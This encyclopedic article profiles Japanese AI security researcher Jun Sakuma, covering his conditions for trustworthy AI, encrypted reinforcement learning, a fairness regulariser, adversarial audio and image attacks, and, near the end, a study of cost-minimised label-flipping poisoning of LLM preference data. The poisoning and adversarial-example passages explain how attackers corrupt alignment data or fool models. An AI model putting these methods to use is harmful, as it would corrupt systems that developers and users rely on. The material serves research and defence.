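# Jun Sakuma on AI security, privacy and trustworthy machine learning in Japan

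## Sakuma's career and his conditions for trusting AI

Jun Sakuma (佐久間淳) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on the security, privacy and fairness of machine learning. He is a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo and directs the AI Security and Privacy Team at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) of RIKEN, a large national research institute. He matters to AI safety in Japan chiefly because he is building a framework for testing language models for misalignment. He took on the project in fiscal 2024, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) is funding it until fiscal 2029 under the K Program, Japan's economic-security research programme. In his first annual report on the project, *大規模言語モデルのミスアライメントに対するレッドチーミング基盤*, Sakuma defines misalignment as behaviour that departs from human expectations and ethics.

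Most of his public remarks on when people should trust AI date from 2021 and early 2022, before that project began and before ChatGPT came out. They mainly concern classifiers, which are programs that sort images, sounds or personal records into categories.

Sakuma took his doctorate in engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) in 2003 and then spent a year at IBM's Tokyo Research Laboratory, according to the University of Tsukuba's profile, *Jun Sakuma*. He returned to Tokyo Tech as an assistant professor in 2004, moved to Tsukuba as an associate professor in 2009 and became a full professor there in 2016, when he also took charge of the RIKEN team. The Institute of Science Tokyo's record, *SAKUMA JUN*, dates his present post to April 2023, when the institute was still Tokyo Tech. It took its current name when it merged with a medical university in October 2024, so the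 National Institute of Informatics (NII), in *Sakuma Jun*, lists him under Tokyo Tech for 2023–2024 and under the Institute of Science Tokyo for 2025. In September 2025 his group's website, Sakuma Lab, still listed a second professorship for him at Tsukuba. Since 2016 he has also sat on an expert committee for the international standards group on identity management and privacy technology. Sakuma (2023), in *AI Security and Privacy Team*, lists a Test of Time Award from the machine-learning conference ECML/PKDD, given to a paper on fairness, among the team's main honours of 2022.

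### Where a learning system can go wrong

People build a learning system by collecting data and training a model, which means using an algorithm to fit the model to the data. They then use the model on new inputs. Someone can do harm at each stage. Anyone who can write to the training set can carry out data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Once the model is in use, an attacker can give it an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that people notice little or nothing but the model gets it wrong. The standard example, which Sakuma shows in his talks, is a photograph of a panda with faint noise added. People still see a panda, but the classifier returns "gibbon". Privacy leakage occurs when personal or confidential information escapes, either from the collected data or through the trained model's outputs.

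The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government set up in February 2024, links these faults to everyday harm in *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026). A leak of training data from a diagnostic system violates patients' privacy, and abnormal outputs in an automated car can cause a crash.

Sakuma's approach to AI starts with the people who want it to fail. In *Safety and Security of AI/Machine learning*, a statement from his Tsukuba years, he wrote that machine learning which works well in the laboratory may not behave as expected in society, because some people intend to misuse it. On a 2020 poster for the RIKEN team, *AIセキュリティ・プライバシーチーム*, he described the aim as AI that works correctly and stably in hostile surroundings, and defined "correctly and stably" as security, privacy and fairness. Fairness fits this focus on attackers less well than the other two, since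 a model can discriminate without being attacked.

### The list of conditions

On 4 February 2022, Sakuma gave a lecture called *人間から信頼されるAIを目指して* (roughly, "Towards AI that people trust"). He argued that as AI moves from simple recognition, such as reading characters, to grave decisions, such as diagnosing patients, people need it to be safe and trustworthy as well as correct. He then listed the requirements for such AI and grouped them.

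| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Necessary conditions | Expert-level quality; compliance with the law |
| Constraints | Stability under environmental change and attack; respect for human rights (self-determination, privacy, fairness) |
| After-the-fact checks | Explainable grounds for the decision; a traceable decision process |

The list was by then almost a year old. Sakuma had shown it on 22 April 2021 to a study group on AI governance at the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), and again five days later at a government hearing on criminal law in the digital age. The record of the hearing includes his slides, *AIによる誤認識・偽造・差別の問題* (2021) ("Misrecognition, forgery and discrimination by AI"), and detailed minutes of what he said, *第９回 成長戦略ワーキング・グループ 議事概要* (2021), from the Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform (規制改革推進会議).

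The JDLA session needs more care, because JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #12* (2021) is an English translation of a reconstruction by the rapporteur, Yuki Kiyomi. Its table of conditions comes from the study group's materials and matches Sakuma's slides, but the reasoning around the table is in Kiyomi's words. Kiyomi writes that society holds doctors and lawyers to professional ethics, so when AI takes over such work, its decisions must be ethically sound too. Sakuma may well have said this at the session, but it appears in neither his slides nor the minutes of the hearing. Kiyomi also explains a "constraint" as something to respect even where it somewhat limits profit. At the hearing, Sakuma described constraints as tying the system's hands and feet to make it more reliable, without mentioning profit.

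### The list applied to a diagnosis

Sakuma Lab works with outside researchers on identifying the type of lymphoma from images of lymph-node tissue. The example below uses a hypothetical model for this task and does not describe their system.

Expert-level quality means that the model errs no more often than a good pathologist, but it will still make some errors. Sakuma told the hearing that a recogniser with 98% accuracy is wrong 2% of the time even when nobody is attacking it. For a hospital group that reads 10,000 slides a year, this would mean 200 wrong diagnoses. Legal compliance, in this case, covers the rules on medical devices and on patients' data. A model that fails either condition is rejected before the others are considered.

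In his talks, Sakuma uses "stability" to mean that small changes to the input do not sway the output. For a car's camera, he named weather, noise and deliberate attack as sources of such changes. For the tissue model, the equivalents would be a different scanner, a paler stain, or noise that somebody adds to a slide on purpose, perhaps to back a false insurance claim. In the lecture, Sakuma noted that adversarial training, a defence in which developers train the model on doctored inputs, is inefficient and lowers accuracy. The hospital may therefore have to choose between a model that does slightly better on clean slides and one that is harder to fool, which is a good reason to class stability as a constraint rather than as part of quality.

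Sakuma's slides give only headings on human rights, but Kiyomi explains them in the JDLA report. Kiyomi writes that taking away people's right to decide for themselves can cause serious problems in medicine and in court, that developers should not use data collected without full consent, and that outsiders should not be able to extract personal information from the model. Under these conditions, the patient with suspected lymphoma would make the final decision about treatment, and the thousands of earlier patients whose tissue slides were used for training would stay anonymous. Sakuma's example for fairness was COMPAS, a program that several American states use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues found that it rated white defendants' risk too low and black defendants' too high. A diagnostic model would be unfair in the same way if it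 missed more cancers in one group of patients than in another.

Sakuma's remaining conditions are that the grounds of a decision be explainable and its process clear, so that people can examine a mistake afterwards. In the 2022 lecture he presented his group's method for explaining the grounds of a decision by showing what would have changed it. For example, the classifier reads a letter as E because it has a line at the bottom (without it, the letter would be F), has a line in the middle (without it, C) and has no line on the right (with one, B). To find such features without naming them in advance, the researchers train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They add one term to the training objective to keep the numbers simple and another to favour numbers that change together with the classifier's decision.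 The result is a set of on-off features that a person can look at.

For a pathologist, an explanation of this type might be that the tissue shows rounded nodules and that without them the model would have classified it as a different lymphoma. The lecture's demonstration used the handwritten letters A to F, not tissue images. According to JDLA's account of Sakuma's talk, faint noise in an image can also make a system give a completely different explanation. A hospital that wants to rely on the explanation after an error therefore needs explanations to be stable too.

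Sakuma sets no thresholds for these conditions. His slides do not specify how much stability is enough, or which condition takes priority when protecting privacy reduces accuracy. A hospital can use the conditions to decide what to ask about, but it has to set its own passing standards.

### What it means for AI to work as intended

Near the end of the 2022 lecture, Sakuma discussed integrity. In classical computer security, a system has integrity if it processes information according to its specification even in a hostile environment. A fooled classifier still meets this definition. It answers "gibbon" even though every multiplication in the network is correct and the parameters are the ones its makers installed. Sakuma therefore proposed that integrity for AI should mean judging and learning as a human would, even in a hostile environment.

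Sakuma recognised that nobody can write a specification for human judgement. He left open the question of how to connect the world of symbols, where specifications exist, to the complex signals that only neural networks can handle. Using human judgement as the standard has other problems too. His lecture began with a chart of image recognition overtaking human accuracy, and a model that is better than people would become less accurate if it judged "as a human would". People also discriminate, so a model that judged exactly as they do could fail his fairness condition. Still, the definition helps explain how a security researcher could come to work on misalignment, which he also measures against what people expect.

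A line in the JDLA report makes a similar argument that if a bug is behaviour that deviates from expectations, then unfair or unstable decisions are bugs and fall within security. The report doesn't attribute the line to a speaker, so it is unclear whether the idea is Sakuma's.

### Attackers, harm and the law

At the April 2021 hearing, Sakuma described AI security as an endless contest. Attackers use AI to design noise that targets AI, so the defence has to be AI as well. In his view, AI stays safe because each side keeps trying to outdo the other, so research on defences can never stop. In 2022 he compared AI security to the security of communications and went through six families of defence, noting for each the attack that defeated it or its limits. If he is right, a system can meet the condition of "stability under attack" only temporarily.

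He also told the hearing there was a risk that he could play a doctored sound from his computer and send a voice command to the members' iPhones without their noticing. Shigeru Takahashi, a scholar of administrative law, later asked how hard such attacks are. Sakuma replied that they are very easy for anyone with some programming ability, provided that the attacker has a certain degree of access to the model, and that they become harder the better its owners guard it. This makes the iPhone risk less alarming, because outsiders cannot easily reach smartphones' speech-recognition models, as someone at the JDLA session had said. Sakuma's worry about fabricated images, videos and text was their volume. He said that people can forge things too, but AI does it skilfully, automatically and in bulk.

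At the hearing, which was about criminal law, Sakuma closed by calling for technical work to protect the quality of AI's decisions. He proposed no offence or statute. Three weeks later, in its opinion *デジタル時代の刑事法の在り方* (2021), the council argued that technical measures alone are not enough and asked the Ministry of Justice to keep criminal law under review. The opinion does not mention Sakuma.

RIKEN publishes two versions of his team's mission, which differ in one clause. Both call for guarantees that private or confidential information does not leak when AI makes decisions, and that attackers cannot manipulate the AI's behaviour. The version on the main RIKEN site, *AI Security and Privacy Team*, adds a guarantee that "AI cannot harm humans against the original AI designers' intent", which the version on the RIKEN AIP centre's own site does not include. Read literally, this covers harm that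 no attacker caused, unlike the other two guarantees, but not harm that the designers intend. The page does not develop the idea, and both sites list the same research subjects, AI security and privacy preservation, so the clause is weak evidence of a separate line of work.

There is little published record of his later talks. On 12 September 2024 he spoke on generative models and AI security at a symposium of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE), *セキュリティと生成AIの協働にむけて* (2024), alongside researchers from the communications institute NICT and the company NEC. The conference listing, *Generative model and AI security*, has keywords, including "large language model", but no abstract. A year later he opened his team's results workshop with a half-hour talk, but RIKEN AIP (2025) gives no title for it.

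Sakuma has no public statement on record about superintelligence or catastrophic risk from AI. He has also not taken a public position on new regulation. His conditions for trusting AI include compliance with the law, but this refers to existing law.

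## Learning from private data and learning without discrimination

Sakuma's list of conditions for trusting AI includes privacy and fairness, which he classes as constraints. Years before he drew up the list, he co-wrote two papers that build such constraints into learning algorithms. The method in the 2008 paper lets two organisations learn from their combined data without showing it to each other. They get the same result as if they had pooled the data, but the computation takes thousands of times longer. The method in the 2012 paper makes a classifier's predictions depend less on a person's sex or race, but also makes them less accurate.

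### Reinforcement learning on encrypted data

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright (2008) asked how two parties could learn a policy together when each one's experience is confidential. Shigenobu Kobayashi was Sakuma's colleague at Tokyo Tech, and Rebecca Wright worked at Rutgers University.

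The parties can divide the experience by time or by observation. When they divide it by time, only one party acts at any moment, so each holds the complete record of its own steps. For example, two companies might mail catalogues to customers whose histories they have promised not to share. When they divide it by observation, both parties act at every step and each sees only part of the situation. For instance, two competing factories each know their own backlog, profit and decision whether to pass a job to the other, and they want a policy that maximises their combined profit.

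The learning algorithm, SARSA, keeps a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the algorithm corrects one entry by

ΔQ(s, a) = α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose that the entry is 50, the reward is 6, the next entry is 60, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new evidence puts the action's value at 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60, which is 10 more than the table has. The algorithm moves a tenth of the way, from 50 to 51.

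Suppose that company A has trained the table so far and company B has just taken the next step. A encrypts every entry with its own key and sends the table to B. B cannot read the entries but can calculate with them, because A has used homomorphic encryption, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In the additive kind, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, much as multiplying 10³ by 10⁴ adds the exponents to give 10⁷. Raising an encrypted number to the ninth power therefore multiplies the hidden number by nine.

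The encryption handles only whole numbers, so the companies first scale the correction up by a public number, here 100. B knows the reward and holds the encrypted 60 and 50. Writing E for encryption, B computes

E(6)¹⁰ × E(60)⁹ × E(50)⁻¹⁰ = E(60 + 540 − 500) = E(100)

B must then divide by 100, which additive encryption does not allow, so the companies use secure multiparty computation (called "secure function evaluation" in the 2008 paper), a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. B subtracts a random number, say 37, from the encrypted 100 and sends the result to A, which decrypts it and sees only 63. In practice B draws the random number from a huge range, so A learns nothing from the result. The companies feed 63 and 37 into a secure division, which gives each of them a random-looking share of the answer,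 1. A encrypts its share and sends it to B, which adds its own share to get E(1). Multiplying by E(50) gives E(51), the updated entry. B has computed this update without seeing any of the values or revealing its experience to A.

Neither factory knows the whole situation, so neither can tell which entry to correct. In the paper's test, each factory has six possible backlogs and two possible actions, giving 12 combinations per factory and 144 entries in the joint table. The factories share a public key, but each holds only part of the private one, so they can decrypt only together. Factory A picks out the 12 entries that fit its own backlog and action, adds an encrypted zero to each to disguise it, and sends them to B. B selects the entry that fits its own side and works out the correction with A's help. It then returns a table with the encrypted correction in the right place and encrypted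 zeros elsewhere. A adds these to its own entries, which changes only one value without revealing to A which one it is.

To act on what they have learned, the parties have to find the action with the highest value. They cannot rank the values under additive encryption because it uses fresh randomness each time, so the encrypted form of 51 may be larger or smaller than that of 47. Instead, they split each value into two random shares and run a separate secure comparison that outputs only the position of the largest value. In the factories' case, A receives this output, so B first shuffles the order of its own actions to stop A from working out which one B will take.

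### What the privacy cost and what it covered

Sakuma and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks using a 1.2 GHz computer. In the random walk, the program moves along a line of 40 positions and earns a reward only at the far end. Company A learned for the first 15,000 steps and Company B for the next 15,000. In the factory task, each factory earned 50 minus the square of its backlog each step, lost 2 for passing on a job, and earned nothing when its queue overflowed.

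| Method | Random walk: time | Random walk: runs that reached the goal | Factories: time | Factories: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all data | 0.9 seconds | 30 of 30 | 5.1 seconds | 90.0 |
| Share only the rewards | not tested | not tested | 5.2 seconds | 87.4 |
| Learn separately | 0.5 seconds | 8 of 30 | 5.8 seconds | 84.2 |
| Encrypted learning | 79 minutes | 30 of 30 | 10 days | 90.0 |
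| Secure multiparty computation throughout | over 81 days | 30 of 30 | over 231 days | 90.0 |

The random-walk figures are for a program that chose its actions at random while learning. When it usually chose the best action found so far, encrypted learning took more than nine hours because of the many secure comparisons. Factories that learned separately earned lower rewards because they learned to act selfishly.

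Encrypted learning gave exactly the same results as learning from pooled data, as the paper's theorems guarantee apart from a negligible rounding error. In the factory task it took about 170,000 times as long, for a table of 144 entries. Exact private learning was therefore possible, and far faster than doing everything by general-purpose secure computation, but on 2008 hardware it was far from practical for a real catalogue business.

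The privacy proofs assume that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but may study everything they receive to learn more. The proofs don't cover a factory that lies about its reward, or what a party can infer from the finished policy and its own data. If the joint policy is for one company to stop mailing a type of customer, and that company can't explain this from its own records, it has learned something about the other company's customers. When the parties choose the best action known so far during training, they also learn the sequence of those choices. In the factory task they see each other's actions anyway, since a factory notices when a job arrives.

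Later work by other researchers deals with leaks through the policy itself. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) adds a penalty to the training objective for how much the program's actions reveal about a sensitive state, measured by the mutual information between the two.

Differential privacy is a more general protection. It guarantees that the published output changes little whether or not any one person's data is included. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's entry and any set S of possible outputs,

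Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one person's data can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, that limit rises to almost 3,000 times, so the guarantee offers little protection.

Sakuma's team at RIKEN now works on differential privacy. Its main recent paper on the subject is *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025), which the security conference NDSS accepted for 2026. They studied how to count which items people have without learning who has what. Sakuma is not an author, but Takao Murakami is a visiting scholar in his team.

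The procedure protects privacy by adding random noise. If users add it themselves, the counts become inaccurate, but if a central collector adds it, the collector holds everyone's raw data and a breach exposes all of it. In the shuffle model, an intermediate server called the shuffler mixes up the users' encrypted messages before the collector decrypts them. The collector can no longer tell who sent what, so less noise is enough, provided that the shuffler and the collector do not collude. Users can also collude with the collector by handing over their own noisy answers, which Murakami and colleagues note can raise the real ε from about 1 to 8.

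An augmented shuffler prevents this by adding the noise itself. Users encrypt their true answers and send them to the shuffler, which drops some at random, adds dummy answers and shuffles the result. In RIKEN's illustration, five users hold the items b, a, c, a and c. The shuffler keeps four of the answers, adds three dummies and passes on the seven items in random order.

The drawback is that communication and computing time grow in proportion to the number of possible items. For a billion items, the earlier augmented protocol would need about 100 terabits of communication and three years of computing. Murakami and colleagues cut this to 260 gigabits and one day. They sort items into groups with a hash function, discard items in unpopular groups, and count only the rest accurately. Each user sends the group and the item together, so the collector doesn't have to contact users twice. The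 item is encrypted in several layers, which the shuffler and the collector remove in turn.

### The prejudice remover

Sakuma's best-known fairness paper is *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), which he wrote with Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho and Hideki Asoh of AIST, a national research institute. Kamishima was the first author and Sakuma the last.

A classifier can discriminate by sex even after the column recording sex is deleted, because other columns carry information about sex, just as an address can reveal race. The paper illustrates this with census records in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. A standard classifier that used sex widened the gap in its predictions to 34 points. Without the column, the gap was still 28 points.

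Kamishima and colleagues therefore penalise the dependence itself. Training looks for the parameters Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

−L(D; Θ) + η R(D, Θ) + (λ/2) ‖Θ‖²

L measures how well the model fits the data D. The last term keeps the parameters small, a standard precaution against overfitting. R is the prejudice remover, and developers choose η to set how much it counts:

R = Σᵢ Σ_y M(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) ln [ P(y | sᵢ) / P(y) ]

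Here sᵢ is person i's group, xᵢ is their other features, and M is the probability the model assigns to decision y. P(y | sᵢ) is the average of these probabilities within the group, and P(y) is the average over everyone. If the two averages are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. R divided by the number of people is the mutual information between the decision and the group. It is zero exactly when the decisions satisfy demographic parity, the fairness condition that a model's outputs have the same distribution in each protected group.

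If a model accepts 60% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size, it accepts 45% overall. The first group contributes 0.6 ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.55) = 0.045, and the second contributes 0.3 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.7 ln(0.70/0.55) = 0.047. Their average, the mutual information, is about 0.046 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). With η = 5, the penalty is 0.23 per applicant, so training can worsen the fit by up to that amount to close the gap. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the mutual information would be only 0.005 nats. The gap would be a third as wide but the penalty about a ninth as large, so the penalty puts much less pressure on small gaps than on large ones.

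The penalty applies to average probabilities, not final decisions. Suppose the model gives everyone in one group a 45% chance, and gives half of the other group 80% and the other half 10%. Both groups average 45%, so the penalty is zero. But a lender who accepts everyone above 50% would accept nobody from the first group and half of the second.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 census records, using logistic regression as the underlying classifier. They compared it with a method by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, which adjusts a different type of classifier until the gap disappears.

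| Method | Accuracy | Gap between men and women in high-income predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| The same without the sex column | 85.0% | 18.4 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |
| Calders and Verwer | 81.3% | −0.2 points |

Roughly 24% of the people had high incomes, so a program that answered "low" for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. At η = 30, the prejudice remover nearly closed the gap, but it did so by making predictions that were nearly useless compared with that baseline. Calders and Verwer's method closed the gap completely and was more accurate than the prejudice remover was at η = 15.

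Kamishima and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes prejudice less efficiently than Calders and Verwer's, but argue that it can still distinguish between individuals, for example by their ability to repay a loan, while Calders and Verwer's raises the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group alike. They support this with artificial data containing two equally useful features, one of which also depends on the group. They conclude from the trained weights that training pushes the model to ignore the group-dependent feature. The weights don't quite fit that reading, because for one group they are 55.3 and −53.0, so the model uses both features heavily and nearly cancels one against the other.

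The paper's influence has come more from its formulation than from these results. A developer can add the penalty to any classifier that outputs probabilities, and AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes it. The paper also won the Test of Time Award at ECML PKDD in 2022. According to the record of a later grant to Kamishima, the award went to the most cited work from the same conference ten years earlier and was the first such award in machine learning to go to Japan. The record lists the number of the grant that funded the winning work, and the 2012 paper acknowledges that grant.

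### The case against parity

The main objection to the prejudice remover is that its goal, demographic parity, can conflict with accuracy and with other fairness criteria. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 30 of 100 in the other. A perfect predictor accepts exactly those 90 people, which violates parity because the acceptance rates differ. To accept 45 from each group, the lender must turn away 15 people who would have repaid and accept 15 who will default, so accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. This also violates equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in each group, because the lender now rejects a quarter of the good applicants in the first group and none in the second.

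Kamishima makes this objection himself. In his Seoul talk, *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning* (2026), he showed that almost none of the common criteria can hold at the same time, so people have to choose one. He also pointed out that fairness can conflict with privacy, because developers need to know who belongs to which group to enforce parity, but some privacy laws forbid them to collect that information. By his account, the European Union has resolved the conflict, because its AI Act lets developers collect sensitive data to correct bias. He reads a note in Japan's guidelines for AI businesses as calling for parity without access to such data, which he considers impossible. Sakuma's list sets no priorities and does not resolve this conflict.

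The defence of parity is that the records may be wrong. The tutorial slides *SSII2023 [TS2] 機械学習と公平性* (2023), from a Japanese symposium on image sensing, explain that equalised odds makes sense only if the observed outcomes are already fair. If a bank's past staff refused good applicants from a minority out of prejudice, a model that matches their decisions repeats that prejudice, so some loss of accuracy against those records is acceptable.

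This is a good reply when the training labels are human judgements, such as past hiring or lending decisions, but a weaker one when they record facts, such as whether a tumour was malignant. If a lymphoma is more common in one group of patients than in another, equal rates of positive diagnosis mean missed cancers in the first group or false alarms in the second. Sakuma's own example of unfairness, the COMPAS program, involved unequal errors, which demographic parity would not necessarily have corrected.

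His team has a newer result for uses where parity is the right goal. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, deals with regression, where a model predicts a number such as a credit score. RIKEN lists it under Kazuto Fukuchi, another visiting scholar in the team.

The prejudice remover acts during training. In post-processing, developers train an ordinary model and then adjust its outputs. They shift each group's scores to a common distribution between the groups' original ones, moving the scores as little as possible. For example, if two groups of equal size have median scores of 70 and 50, both medians move to 60. Scores at each of the other ranks are averaged in the same way.

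According to the 2023 tutorial slides, enforcing fairness during training may give the better trade-off because developers have more freedom in designing the model. The ICML paper proves that in regression, post-processing can do as well as any method that satisfies parity if developers start from an optimal ordinary model and can estimate the shifts accurately enough. The theorem measures error against the best predictor that satisfies parity, not against the true outcomes, so post-processing does not recover the accuracy lost by requiring parity.

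## Attacks on trained models and defences against them

Sakuma also lists stability under attack as a constraint. His and his team's early papers on the subject dealt with systems that process audio and images, and their later ones deal with language models.

The usual objection to defences in this field is that researchers test them on known attacks, and they then fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs an attack around it. In his 2022 lecture, Sakuma gave the example of an attack published by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that defeated both defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs, and several methods of detecting doctored inputs. Defences with a mathematical guarantee avoid this problem, but he noted that they work only for small models or cover only a limited range of changes to the input.

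### Sounds and images that fool classifiers

To make an adversarial example, an attacker solves an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a wrong answer l, the attacker looks for the change v that makes this sum as small as possible:

Loss(x + v, l) + ε‖v‖

The first term is small when the model outputs l, and the second is small when the change is slight. The number ε sets the balance between them. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate which small changes reduce the loss fastest.

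Until 2018, researchers could fool speech recognisers built on recurrent networks with adversarial audio only by feeding the sound file directly into the model. When they played the sound aloud, echoes and noise spoiled the effect. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, overcame the problem by averaging the loss over simulated rooms and background noise. They assumed the attacker had full access to the recogniser, DeepSpeech.

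They altered two four-second clips of music so that DeepSpeech would transcribe each as one of three short phrases, such as "hello world". All six altered clips worked every time, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. However, they had played 500 intermediate versions ten times each for every combination and reported the one with the least added noise that never failed, so the 100% success rate shows only that such clips exist. No participant in a listening test heard the target phrase. The added sound had between 5% and 95% of the music's power, so people may well have noticed something odd in the noisier clips.

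In his slides, Sakuma calls this the world's first audio adversarial example to work in the physical world. The paper's claim is narrower, because another group had already attacked an older type of recogniser over the air. The result meant that defenders could not rely on echoes and noise for protection, though keeping the model's parameters secret still helped. The best attack at the time that did not need the parameters could produce at most two words, even when researchers fed the file directly into the model. Yakura and Sakuma suggested training recognisers on such adversarial examples. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), which cites their work, instead combines a recogniser's outputs for many noisy copies of a recording.

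Sakuma's slides also cover a 2020 paper on image attacks that he wrote with Yakura and Youhei Akimoto. They generated patches that make a network misread a photograph as a speed-limit sign. People take the patches for natural objects, so an inspector looking for suspicious stickers would miss them.

The same effect can protect people. Someone who shares photos online may not want companies to classify them automatically, but may still want the originals back. In *Reversible Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) proposed altering each photo to fool the classifier and hiding a record of the alteration in the photo. The owner can use the record to restore the original exactly. Sakuma co-authored a later version, *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me*, but was not involved in this first one.

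Hiding the record alters the photo a second time, which can make it less likely to fool the classifier. In a test on 10,000 photos, the best method fooled the classifier 99.4% of the time before this step and 95.8% after it. Another method's rate fell from 98.8% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues tested only one classifier, to which the owner had full access, so the test doesn't show whether the photos would fool a company's private system. They also didn't test what happens if a company adapts to the scheme. The 2018 version uses no secret key, so a company that knows the scheme could extract the record and restore the photo, as the owner can.

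A more recent team paper, *Invisible but Detected* (2025), presents both an attack on and a defence for LiDAR, the laser sensor that many automated cars use to detect objects. RIKEN explains that a mirror sheet can create a false shadow in the laser data, which makes the detector report an object that is not there. A defender could therefore check whether any laser light came back from the supposed object.

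### Attackers inside the training process

Sakuma's 2008 encrypted learning method assumed that all parties follow the protocol. His team has since studied dishonest participants in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. In a 2024 paper on models made of decision trees, a dishonest participant adds a tree that makes a hidden attribute leak. According to RIKEN, the attack always recovered the attribute's true value. Organisations that train models this way therefore need to check what their partners add.

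Another 2024 paper from the team, *Parameter Matching Attack*, is about data poisoning that makes a data set useless for training. Data owners could use this against companies that train on their data without permission.

The team's main result on poisoning concerns preference data, which are pairs of model answers labelled by which one a person prefers. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores predict people's choices:

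Pr[y preferred to z] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))

If y scores 2 points higher than z, the reward model predicts that people will choose y 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers while keeping its behaviour close to what it was before. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. With either method, an annotator who labels harmful answers as better pushes the language model towards giving them.

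In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how many labels such an annotator has to flip. Sakuma is not an author, but his team lists the paper and the K Program partly funded it. The attacker can see the labelled data and change the labels, but cannot change the prompts or answers.

In the simplest case, the reward model's score is a weighted sum of n features that a language model computes for each answer, and training adjusts only the weights. The labels then affect the result only through n totals, one per feature. Suppose there is one feature and four comparisons, in which the preferred answer scores higher on it by 1, 1, 1 and 3. Flipping the first three labels changes the total by the same amount as flipping only the fourth. Training produces the same reward model in both cases, so an attacker can get the effect of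 three flips with one.

Kusaka and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips. Let Δ be the list of label changes in the original attack, and PΔ the part of it that affects the totals (technically, its projection onto the space spanned by the features). Then

flips needed ≥ ‖PΔ‖₂² / ‖PΔ‖∞

The numerator is the sum of the squares of PΔ's entries, and the denominator is their largest absolute value. In the example, Δ is (−1, −1, −1, 0) and PΔ is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75). The numerator and denominator are both 0.75, so the attacker needs at least one flip, and here one is enough. If the assumptions hold, the bound covers every attacker who wants that exact reward model, including adaptive ones, unlike a test on known attacks.

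An attacker needs to change fewer labels when there are few features relative to the number of comparisons, because many different sets of labels then give the same totals and the attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest changes. When there are more features than comparisons, different sets of labels generally give different totals, so the attacker has no such choice.

Kusaka and colleagues tested this on three language models, which they trained in full with DPO. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and reduced the number of flips.

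| Data set and model | Comparisons per feature | Fewer flips | Increase in answer length: original attack | Increase in answer length: cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
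| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flipped labels grows steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. There was no reduction on a third data set, which had only 3,820 comparisons. The largest reduction was on Phi-3.5-mini, but the attack with fewer flips had only half the effect. It still flipped about 5,600 of 160,800 labels, which is a lot for one annotator but not for a dishonest labelling contractor.

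For auditors, the share of wrong labels is a poor measure of the danger, because a few well-chosen flips can do as much harm as many random ones. It would make sense to first recheck the comparisons that most influence the reward model, and to have several people label them independently. Developers can also use the bound in reverse to work out how far an untrusted annotator with k labels could shift the reward model. Kusaka and colleagues did not test any auditing methods. Their exact bound also assumes fixed features, and the guaranteed minimum can be much lower when training changes the features too.

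### Diffusion language models

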